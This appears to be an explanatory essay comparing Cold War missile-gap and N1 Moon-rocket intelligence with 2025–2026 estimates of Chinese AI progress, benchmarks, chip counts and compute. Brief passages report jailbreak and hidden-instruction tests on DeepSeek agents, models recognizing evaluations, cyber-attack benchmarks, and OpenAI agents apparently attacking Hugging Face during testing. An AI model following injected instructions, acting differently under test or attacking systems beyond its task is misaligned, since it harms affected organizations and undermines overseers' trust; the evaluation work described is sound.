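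In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies calculated that a Soviet force of 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would be very likely to inflict severe damage on American bomber bases. The majority saw no sign of the crash program needed to build such a force, and predicted a smaller one. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed because he thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority". He predicted 880 launchers by mid-1964.

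By August 1960 nobody had positively identified an operational Soviet launch site, or any troops training to use one. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three hypothetical programs, which would reach 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of central intelligence chose the middle one, the Air Force the largest, and the Army and Navy the smallest. The Army's intelligence chief also objected to the method, arguing that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

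He was right, but the evidence was harder to interpret than it looks now. In an annex to the June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies reported that they had examined about 100 suspected areas and that most of them probably held no ICBMs. The analysts wrote that they could not tell whether they lacked confirmed sites because the Soviets had hidden them in places the agencies could not see or because the Soviets had built very few.

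The analysts filled gaps in their evidence with assumptions about industry and the pace of the program. They calculated that a single large factory could have supplied the armed forces with 125 to 200 missiles by mid-1961, but they had not identified the factory. Better evidence appeared in a footnote, which cited a clandestine source with a good record. According to the source, senior Soviet officers had said that talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs was only "idle talk", meant to impress the West.

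In the main text of the June 1961 estimate, the Air Force's intelligence chief cited "extreme Soviet security" and poor coverage of suspected areas among his reasons for believing the Soviets had at least 120 launchers. By this reasoning, even a search that found no missiles would have been evidence that the Soviets had hidden them well.

The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, and would receive more of both if the Soviet force was large. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave lower figures. But self-interest can't explain the whole disagreement, because the State Department bought no missiles and its intelligence chief still put the number at 75 to 125, above the main estimate.

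### What the satellites found

In September 1961 the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors have blacked out most of the passage on the new sources, but the published text still shows that coverage had improved greatly since mid-1960 and that the agencies had positively identified missile complexes for the first time. This fits the record of the CORONA satellites, which began to succeed in August 1960. Gresham, writing on a military history website, adds that the agencies also used information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

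Analysts could answer the question from photographs because these missiles were hard to hide. An R-7 needed a railway line, a massive pad and storage for several tank cars of propellant. Analysts also knew what to look for, because the sites closely resembled installations they had seen at the test ranges. The agencies now had good photographs of more than half the territory where ICBM sites were most likely.

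A rough calculation shows how much difference this made. In June the agencies had thought there were 10 to 15 operational complexes. If there were 12, scattered at random over the likely territory, a search of one-tenth of it would miss them all about 28 percent of the time, so finding none would prove little. A search of half would find one or none only about three times in a thousand. By September the analysts had found only one complex that they thought might already be operational, at Plesetsk in the north. Their range went as high as 25 launchers because they allowed for a few undetected complexes.

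The same evidence confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Soviet missiles were a formidable threat, but mainly to America's allies. The agencies' June estimate of this medium-range force was almost exactly right, although their ICBM estimate was still badly wrong.

### Who gained from the missile gap

Khrushchev wanted protection and influence at a low price. His son told Project Jukebox, an oral history archive in Alaska, that Soviet leaders constantly expected an American attack. He said that in 1959 Khrushchev proposed to cut the armed forces from five million people to half a million and to stop building missiles once he had 400. If foreigners believed he already had a large missile force, he could feel safer while he built a small one. He could also frighten countries that let the Americans use their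 territory. Time's *Calculated Thrust* reports that he warned them the Soviet Union would strike any base used in an attack on it.

In Washington, the missile gap was useful to politicians and to the Air Force. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960 and, according to JFK: The Last Speech, believed in it. Gresham writes that the commander of the American bomber and missile forces pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the country built.

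Secrecy about missiles also caused trouble inside the Soviet Union. In memoirs that Time published as *On Soviet Missile Development*, Khrushchev recalled that Soviet leaders had kept missile matters secret even from their own military commanders. The leaders relented when they realized uninformed commanders would make serious mistakes in a war.

### Did Khrushchev's bluff succeed?

Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles worked as publicity for about four years. In June 1961 American analysts observed that Soviet leaders had impressed many people with strength they did not yet have, but the same analysts still overestimated the number of Soviet launchers by a factor of at least ten.

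Khrushchev needed the Americans to be cautious without building more missiles, but they kept building them. By October 1962, according to a popular account on Weapons and Warfare, he had about 20 unreliable ICBMs and the United States had 160. That month he agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles he had sent to Cuba, a few weeks after TASS had claimed that Soviet rockets were so powerful that the country needed no launch sites abroad. Military History Online's *Cuban Missile Crisis* asks why he backed down if he was making missiles like sausages. His weakness in ICBMs is probably part of the answer, though even a leader with many more would have had good reason to avoid a nuclear war.

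Khrushchev's bluff only partly explains the American missile buildup. The United States already had large missile programs under way by early 1960, and it built about 1,000 Minutemen after its own analysts had found that the gap did not exist. The Air Force, Congress and the missile makers had other reasons to want these weapons. Khrushchev's boasts made them easier to justify, and the Soviet Union, which had supposedly been ahead, then had to catch up.

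Khrushchev's successors did catch up, at enormous expense, and this time American analysts made the opposite error. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that in the 1960s analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces. It also says that this policy eventually destroyed the Soviet economy, which seems too much to attribute to one cause. The Living Moon notes that the missile effort also took resources from human spaceflight, so the N1 was competing for money with the missiles that Khrushchev had claimed to have ten years earlier.

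### A plan to disguise the N1

By early 1969 Soviet officials had a real Moon rocket, the N1, that they preferred not to discuss. Even if its first two launches succeeded, a cosmonaut could not land on the Moon for at least two more years, and the Americans planned to land that summer. But if an N1 reached orbit, foreign trackers would notice its huge payload.

On 4 February 1969, seventeen days before the first launch, Yuri Mozzhorin completed a plan for what to announce about it. According to RussianSpaceWeb, he sent the memorandum to Keldysh with draft press releases. He advised against announcing a new rocket, because people would take it as a sign that the Soviet Union was stepping up its Moon program. He proposed a different announcement for each of three outcomes.

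| Outcome | When to announce it | What to announce |
|---|---|---|
| The payload reaches Earth orbit but cannot leave for the Moon | On the second day | A heavy Kosmos satellite, launched to test a rocket for large space stations and planetary probes |
| The payload heads for the Moon | After two days of silence | Zond 7, in wording based on the announcement of Zond 6 |
| The payload misses the Moon and travels 500,000 kilometers out before turning back | After two days of silence | Zond 7, a research flight into deep space |

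One of the three texts prepared for Gagarin's flight would have admitted his death. The three texts prepared for the N1 in 1969 were all meant to hide the rocket's purpose, and none covered a failure to reach orbit.

The memorandum also shows that the denial of the Moon race began before the Soviet Union had lost it. Mozzhorin wrote that propaganda was already presenting Soviet spaceflight as advancing evenly in all directions, with large space stations as the next step. The reason he gave was that the N1 had fallen behind Apollo. If the N1 stayed out of public view, the government could later deny that it had been racing.

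The story was partly true, which made it more convincing. Soviet designers had long been interested in space stations, and in 1971 the Soviet Union launched the first one, Salyut 1. But in February 1969 the government's order to land a cosmonaut on the Moon was still in force.

### Twenty years of denial

After Apollo 11 landed that July, Soviet officials could use the story that Mozzhorin had described. In 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite said, "It turned out that the Russians were never in the race at all." Siddiqi quotes him in *Fighting Each Other* and adds that the American landing now looked to some people like a hollow victory. If the Soviet Union had not been competing, the United States had spent billions of dollars on a race without an opponent.

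The American government knew that the Soviets were in the Moon race. A satellite photographed an N1 Moon rocket on its pad on 11 August 1968, and President Johnson had the picture eleven days later. As late as December 1973, American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviets still meant to land on the Moon. But the government kept its satellite photographs secret, which is partly why Americans were mistaken about the race. The public heard mainly rumors and the speculation of a few Western observers.

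In August 1989, Sergei Leskov, a science journalist at *Izvestiia*, finally described in the Soviet press how the country had failed to land on the Moon. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, glasnost, had been loosening censorship for several years, but Glavlit had repeatedly refused to let Leskov publish his essay, and he needed a senior minister's personal permission. Few Soviet readers had heard of the N1 or knew what the Moon program had cost, which Leskov put at 4.5 billion rubles. Other journalists soon followed him, and engineers whose names had been secret began to give interviews.

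The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, while the denial that there had been a Moon race lasted about twenty. American officials had to correct the first mistake because they were planning for a possible war, and by 1961 they had satellites that could photograph Soviet missile sites. Nobody with access to the evidence about the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had a comparable reason to publish it.

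In his chapter in Andrews and Siddiqi, Siddiqi writes of the early space program, "The less we knew, the more seemed possible." This fits the missile gap, but by 1974 people who knew just as little about the N1 had concluded that there was no Moon program. In both cases, observers assumed that what was hidden resembled what they could see. They saw a powerful rocket after Sputnik and imagined hundreds more like it, then concluded that no Soviet Moon rocket had ever existed because they saw none after Apollo 11.

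## What is hidden and what is visible in state-linked AI programs

American analysts had to estimate the N1's thrust from photographs because no outsider could fire its engines. By contrast, anyone with enough computer hardware can run many of the best Chinese AI models, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing center, downloaded it from a public website and ran it on their own servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

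A state-linked AI program is one that a government runs, funds, directs or can compel. Such a program can still hide a great deal. Outsiders can't run a model that its developer keeps internal, and they can rarely see how armed forces use AI, how many chips a company controls, or how many training runs have failed.

| | Soviet space program | Chinese AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the work | State design bureaus, mostly for the armed forces | Competing companies, along with military and defense-industry researchers |
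| What outsiders can test | Nothing, though they could track flights and record signals | Any open-weight model |
| What leaves a physical trace | Launch pads, rockets in the open, flights | Data centers, but not the training runs inside them |
| Who reports failures | Officials, when they could not hide them | The developer, if it chooses to |
| What counts as being ahead | Space firsts, then a Moon landing | Test scores, price, number of users or military usefulness |

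### Who does the work and what leaves a trace

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes Chinese AI as a competitive commercial industry rather than a centrally planned program. ByteDance keeps its chatbot, Doubao, closed and competes for Chinese consumers. Z.ai earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by setting up models for businesses, and MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue abroad. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service, while DeepSeek publishes its own to attract researchers.

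Soviet design bureaus competed with each other, as Chinese AI companies do, but American analysts thought the industry mainly filled orders from its customers. An analyst who treats every Chinese release as a step in a state plan could make the same mistake. But the Chinese companies are far more visible than the bureau led by Korolev, whose very name the Soviet government kept secret. Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI could report the company's 2025 revenue ($105 million), its market value and its founders' university.

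Physical traces reveal less about AI programs than they did about rockets. The N1 needed its own launch complex, which satellites could photograph. Training a large model also takes a large data center, but a company can rent one abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that data centers elsewhere in Asia rent computing capacity to Chinese companies. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, and Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases since then because it has fewer advanced chips. A count of only the data centers inside China would have missed the rented chips.

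Failures are even harder to detect. American radar detected most Soviet launches, including many that Moscow never announced, but it cannot detect a failed training run. Unless someone at the company talks about the failure, outsiders learn only about the models that worked well enough to release. The result is similar to the Soviet practice of announcing only successes, although a company can achieve it without censors.

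### DeepSeek in January 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step. Within days the American stock market lost about $1 trillion. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the chip maker Nvidia briefly lost 17 percent and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent in a day. Investors were alarmed that the model was good and that DeepSeek was giving it away. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

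Much of the alarm was about a cost of less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. The company had used 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

This sum covered only the final training of V3. It left out salaries, earlier research, the trial runs in which DeepSeek's engineers compared designs, methods and data, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek had stated in the same report that it was not counting the earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated the number as the price of catching up with American companies. Readers of the 1958 missile estimate had made a similar mistake when they overlooked a footnote and took 500 missiles for a forecast. A low figure for one training run was evidence of efficient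 engineering, but not a measure of DeepSeek's total spending to reach that point.

People who inferred from R1 that Chinese models were close behind American ones had better evidence. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, finds that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones was smallest around the time of R1's release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, and nearly all the leading American models are closed.

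Eight months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published the US government's own evaluation. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and in cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting security flaws, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

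DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Testers also hid hostile instructions in the working material of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

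CAISI's evaluation could not show whether the alarm of January 2025 was justified at the time, because one of the American models it tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost seven months after R1. The evaluation found in 2025 that one American model did work of similar quality for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best, but by spring 2026 a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

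The official announcement was also plainly political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited President Trump's AI policy for the evaluation and said that "American AI dominates". Nine months later David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described GLM-5.2 as "just a tick below" a leading American model and added that the country could not risk slowing its companies down (Geo News, *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). In Washington, a wide American lead in AI can now serve as proof of good policy and a narrow one as an argument against regulation, whereas in the 1950s only a large missile gap was useful there.

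### One Chinese model, two months behind or eight

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released some two months earlier.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the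 time. To express the lag in months, CAISI looked for the date when American models had reached V4 Pro's level.

A single score hides large differences between subjects.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
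| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |

The mathematics contests are now too easy to show much about the gap. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored at least 90 percent on each. The results on the two non-public tests are more worrying for DeepSeek. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes without meaning to, because copies spread across the internet. In the Hindustan Times article, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment says Chinese laboratories seem to "teach to the test", possibly unwittingly. He puts them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Secrecy of the questions doesn't fully explain V4 Pro's poor results, though, because it also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public.

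DeepSeek published true results from a favorable selection of tests. CAISI repeated one of these tests and got the same score. American evaluators could correct the favorable impression by running other tests themselves, whereas nobody could run such checks on the Moon probes that TASS never announced.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that its chart shows the American lead growing while an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. CAISI does have an interest in the answer, since its task under the president's AI plan is to evaluate "adversary" systems. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and Tveit Ihle, who had no such mandate, reached a similar figure for private tests. CAISI's estimate of the size of the gap is therefore easier to trust than the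 claim that the gap is widening.

### The gap through the rest of 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, also measured the gap, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to compare open-weight models with closed ones from January to May. The average difference was 8 points, compared with 7 the previous October. Some American models are open and some Chinese ones closed, so the comparison is not strictly between China and the United States. But the highest-scoring open model in Epoch's data that spring was Chinese, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and the highest-scoring closed ones were American. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, though Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap.

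*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only cyber ability. It finds a smaller gap between open-weight models and the frontier than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. Later in the year, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cyber version of Epoch's index to Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also published an estimate in September, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

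| Measured by | When in 2026 | Models and subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
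| Mozilla | September | Open-weight models | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Autumn | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

A lag of roughly four to eight months fits all of these results. They don't establish a trend, because the groups used different tests and each new release changes the comparison. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

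*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test in July of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose gap with the best American models varied by task. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. It also tried to build attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

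The evaluators called these results preliminary, and they based the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. They also limited how much text each model could read and write during the network attack, so a model that works at greater length might have gone further with a higher limit. The model still completed the whole attack in one of ten tries, though the network had no defenders.

Gaps measured in percent are harder to interpret than gaps measured in months because they depend heavily on how hard the tests are. Two models that look almost equal on easy questions can be far apart on difficult ones. In July Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the gap had shrunk from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US*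 (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, a difference of more than a quarter. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added.

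A Tom's Hardware reporter also estimates that the lag could grow to nine months because of tighter chip rules and new defenses against distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. American officials and companies believe that Chinese developers rely on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, and Anthropic have both accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Exame found no public reply from Moonshot, but several other Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Tests of the finished model can't settle the matter, because a laboratory that depends on a rival's answers may score as well as one that could reach the same level alone. The independent laboratory would be far better placed to take the lead.

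### What Chinese military experts write

Civilian models are only part of the competition. A second article in The Cipher Brief argues that an American lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to put new technology to use. On this view, the important question is how well China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use the models it has, and outsiders cannot learn that by downloading the models.

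*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined 58 articles that PLA officers, defense engineers and academics published in Chinese-language journals between 2016 and 2020. The writers expected AI to make it easier to find and hit targets. They also worried about what American AI could do to China. The systems they feared included a long-range anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits security flaws. Some thought such systems could overwhelm Chinese air defenses or leave too little time to respond to an attack.

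CSET found that these writers tended to overestimate American military AI relative to what open sources showed. Some cited outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and deployments. CSET compared their fears to the American belief in a missile gap, except that this time the state that outsiders regard as secretive was overestimating the more open one. Openness had not prevented the error, since the United States publishes many plans and budget requests, and a foreign reader can mistake a planned weapon for an existing one. Korolev made a similar mistake in 1956 when he believed that the Americans had already tried to launch a satellite.

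The Chinese writers may also have had reasons to exaggerate the gap with the United States. CSET notes that they often used it to justify faster research and more investment. Soviet designers had used news of American rockets in the same way.

A second study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, covers 59 articles from 2020 to 2022. In it CSET reports that many Chinese defense experts feared the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They described trouble collecting and managing military data, building high-end sensors, securing networks and maintaining communications in a major war. They also thought the PLA's standards and testing were too weak. Many were wary of using AI that commanders could not trust, because it might kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a war. The earlier study also reported that the PLA was short of advanced chips and of people with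 enough technical knowledge.

These articles are better evidence than speeches by Chinese leaders, because the writers were closer to the work and admitted weaknesses. Soviet censors would never have let an engineer publish an article on the N1's missing test stand. But writers who want more money for testing have a reason to stress that testing is poor, and secret projects presumably don't appear in journals. The newest articles are also from 2022, before any of the models discussed above existed. They support the conclusion that the PLA had serious problems with AI then, but they can't show how many of those problems remain.

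### False gaps and real surprises

The missile gap makes some American specialists wary of claims that China is ahead. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that the United States repeatedly rushed to close gaps during the Cold War and learned much later that the Soviets had been struggling. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told senators in 2023 that he had set up and led the Pentagon's two main organizations for putting AI into use (*Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*). In a podcast that CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025) introduces, he challenged the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race.

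The Washington Times (2024) reported that AI specialists working with the Pentagon had warned it against the opposite error, overestimating the American advantage, and said that China was already ahead in some areas. China's 2021 tests of hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, lend the warning some support. The tests reportedly surprised American intelligence officials (Fox News, *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*). General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, called one test "very close" to a Sputnik moment. William Hartung, a critic of military spending, replied that the comparison did not hold up and could help start another arms race on false premises. Both may have been right, since a test can surprise analysts without changing the military balance.

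The best-documented surprise in AI hardware is a reported Chinese prototype of a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest details on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and Western governments have kept them out of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built the prototype earlier that year with help from former ASML engineers. Some of the recruits worked under false names, as Korolev did when he wrote for *Pravda*. If China could make such machines, it could escape the chip shortage that most forecasts of a lasting American lead depend on.

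According to Reuters, the Shenzhen prototype could generate the light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Similarly, satellites photographed the N1 on its pad several years before anyone could know whether it would work, and it never did. The prototype is evidence that China is trying hard and has come further than many outsiders thought, but it is much weaker evidence about when China will have the chips.

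Published models can surprise people too. The Hindustan Times article reports that early in 2026 Chinese developers themselves doubted they would overtake American models before 2030. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, a founder of Z.ai predicted that the company would match the best American model of the day by early 2027. Evaluators could test GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release, but not before. Open weights help outsiders correct their mistakes about a model sooner, but don't warn them about the next one.

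### The same questions for American laboratories

American AI development is also state-linked by the definition used here, because the US government can compel the leading laboratories even though they are private companies. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone in response. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

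In some respects outsiders know less about American models than about Chinese ones. Epoch's data include estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch gives figures between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, and rates them "likely". It has only a "speculative" figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, and none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro. The contrast is more between open and closed models than between countries, since the figure for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is also speculative.

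Access for testing is unequal too. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, so that the models would not refuse dangerous tasks. A foreign analyst can use only the public version. If it refuses to write an attack program, the analyst can't tell how good the program would have been. American officials can therefore test both countries' models at close to full strength, while Chinese officials can do this only for Chinese models.

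Neither side's public tests cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Epoch, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Most of the lags in the table above are measured between release dates. If an American company holds back a finished model for several months, the true American lead is larger than the published one, and it is smaller if a Chinese company does so. During the June restrictions OpenAI also postponed the public release of GPT-5.6. A comparison of only the products available that month would have shown an unusually small gap, partly because of a decision in Washington.

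Some of the most important claims about the companies' progress come from the companies. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models are speeding up their own research. If this is true, a small lead could grow quickly. But the research happens on internal projects, so outsiders can't test the claim the way they can test a model they have downloaded. A company that wants investment also has a reason to give a high estimate of the speedup.

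American laboratories report failures, though not always first. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the website from which CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company established only on 20 July that its own agents, which it had been testing, had probably carried out the attack. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, also published accounts. Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* introduces a podcast on which senior policy staff from OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the breach.

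The public waited about six weeks for a detailed account of this failure, compared with twenty years for the N1. But the first report came from the victim, before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no other organization would have had anything to disclose.

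## Methods for estimating an opaque AI program

Outsiders have to estimate what a closed AI program is doing from its finished models, chip purchases, buildings and documents, and from people willing to talk about it, because they can't count on the victim of an accident to tell them.

Much of the recent work on these methods comes from researchers who want governments to agree on limits to AI and therefore ask whether a country could cheat. Intelligence analysts have to answer nearly the same question, which is whether a large project could exist without anyone abroad knowing.

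### Testing released models

To test a model, evaluators need access to it and a set of tasks they can mark. They get a score, which they can compare with other models' scores or convert into a lag in months, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The method cannot work without a model to test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools.

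Scher thinks tests can be useful even when outsiders know little about how a model was made. If countries had agreed to freeze their computing power and research, an unexplained jump in test scores would suggest that somebody was breaking the agreement. The jump would justify an investigation but would not show where the improvement came from.

### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to count than most military equipment because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory these chips need. Analysts can therefore start from the sellers' financial disclosures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership, for instance, starts partly from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five biggest customers supply about half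 of its data center revenue.

Estimates of computing power are usually given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of Chinese computing power in this unit.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
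| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much computing China's models need for training and for serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. The count also does not account for chips that have worn out.

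Legal purchases are the part of the total known most accurately, because the sellers are public companies. Smuggled chips are much harder to estimate. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, smugglers have used foreign shell companies and labeled shipments as tea or toys. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on chips missing from legitimate supply chains and the other on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales.

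The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. The true total would be about 375,000 if that were 80 percent of it, and 3 million if it were 10 percent. Epoch considers detection rates across this range, then reduces the result because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

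A single court case can change such an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Analysts can avoid some of this guesswork by identifying the scarcest component and estimating how much a program could make with it. For Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, that component is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. An estimate like this is more useful than a precise central figure because its conclusion holds even if the inputs are wrong by a factor of ten. The analysts who imagined 500 Soviet missiles in 1957 would have done better to ask how many launch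 pads the Soviets could afford for a rocket as awkward as the R-7.

### One compute estimate, worked through

Suppose analysts believe that a program used all 100,000 of its H100s for one training run. They can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40 percent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time 100,000 H100s would perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

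Each input is uncertain, and modest changes add up.

| Case | Chips | Share of peak speed | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70,000 | 30% | 60 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Central | 100,000 | 40% | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| High | 140,000 | 50% | 120 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |

The high case is almost seven times the low one, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each input's range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 80 percent range for the result is about 1.6 to 4.9 × 10²⁶, which still spans a factor of three. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year since 2010. At that rate, a factor of three equals about nine months of growth.

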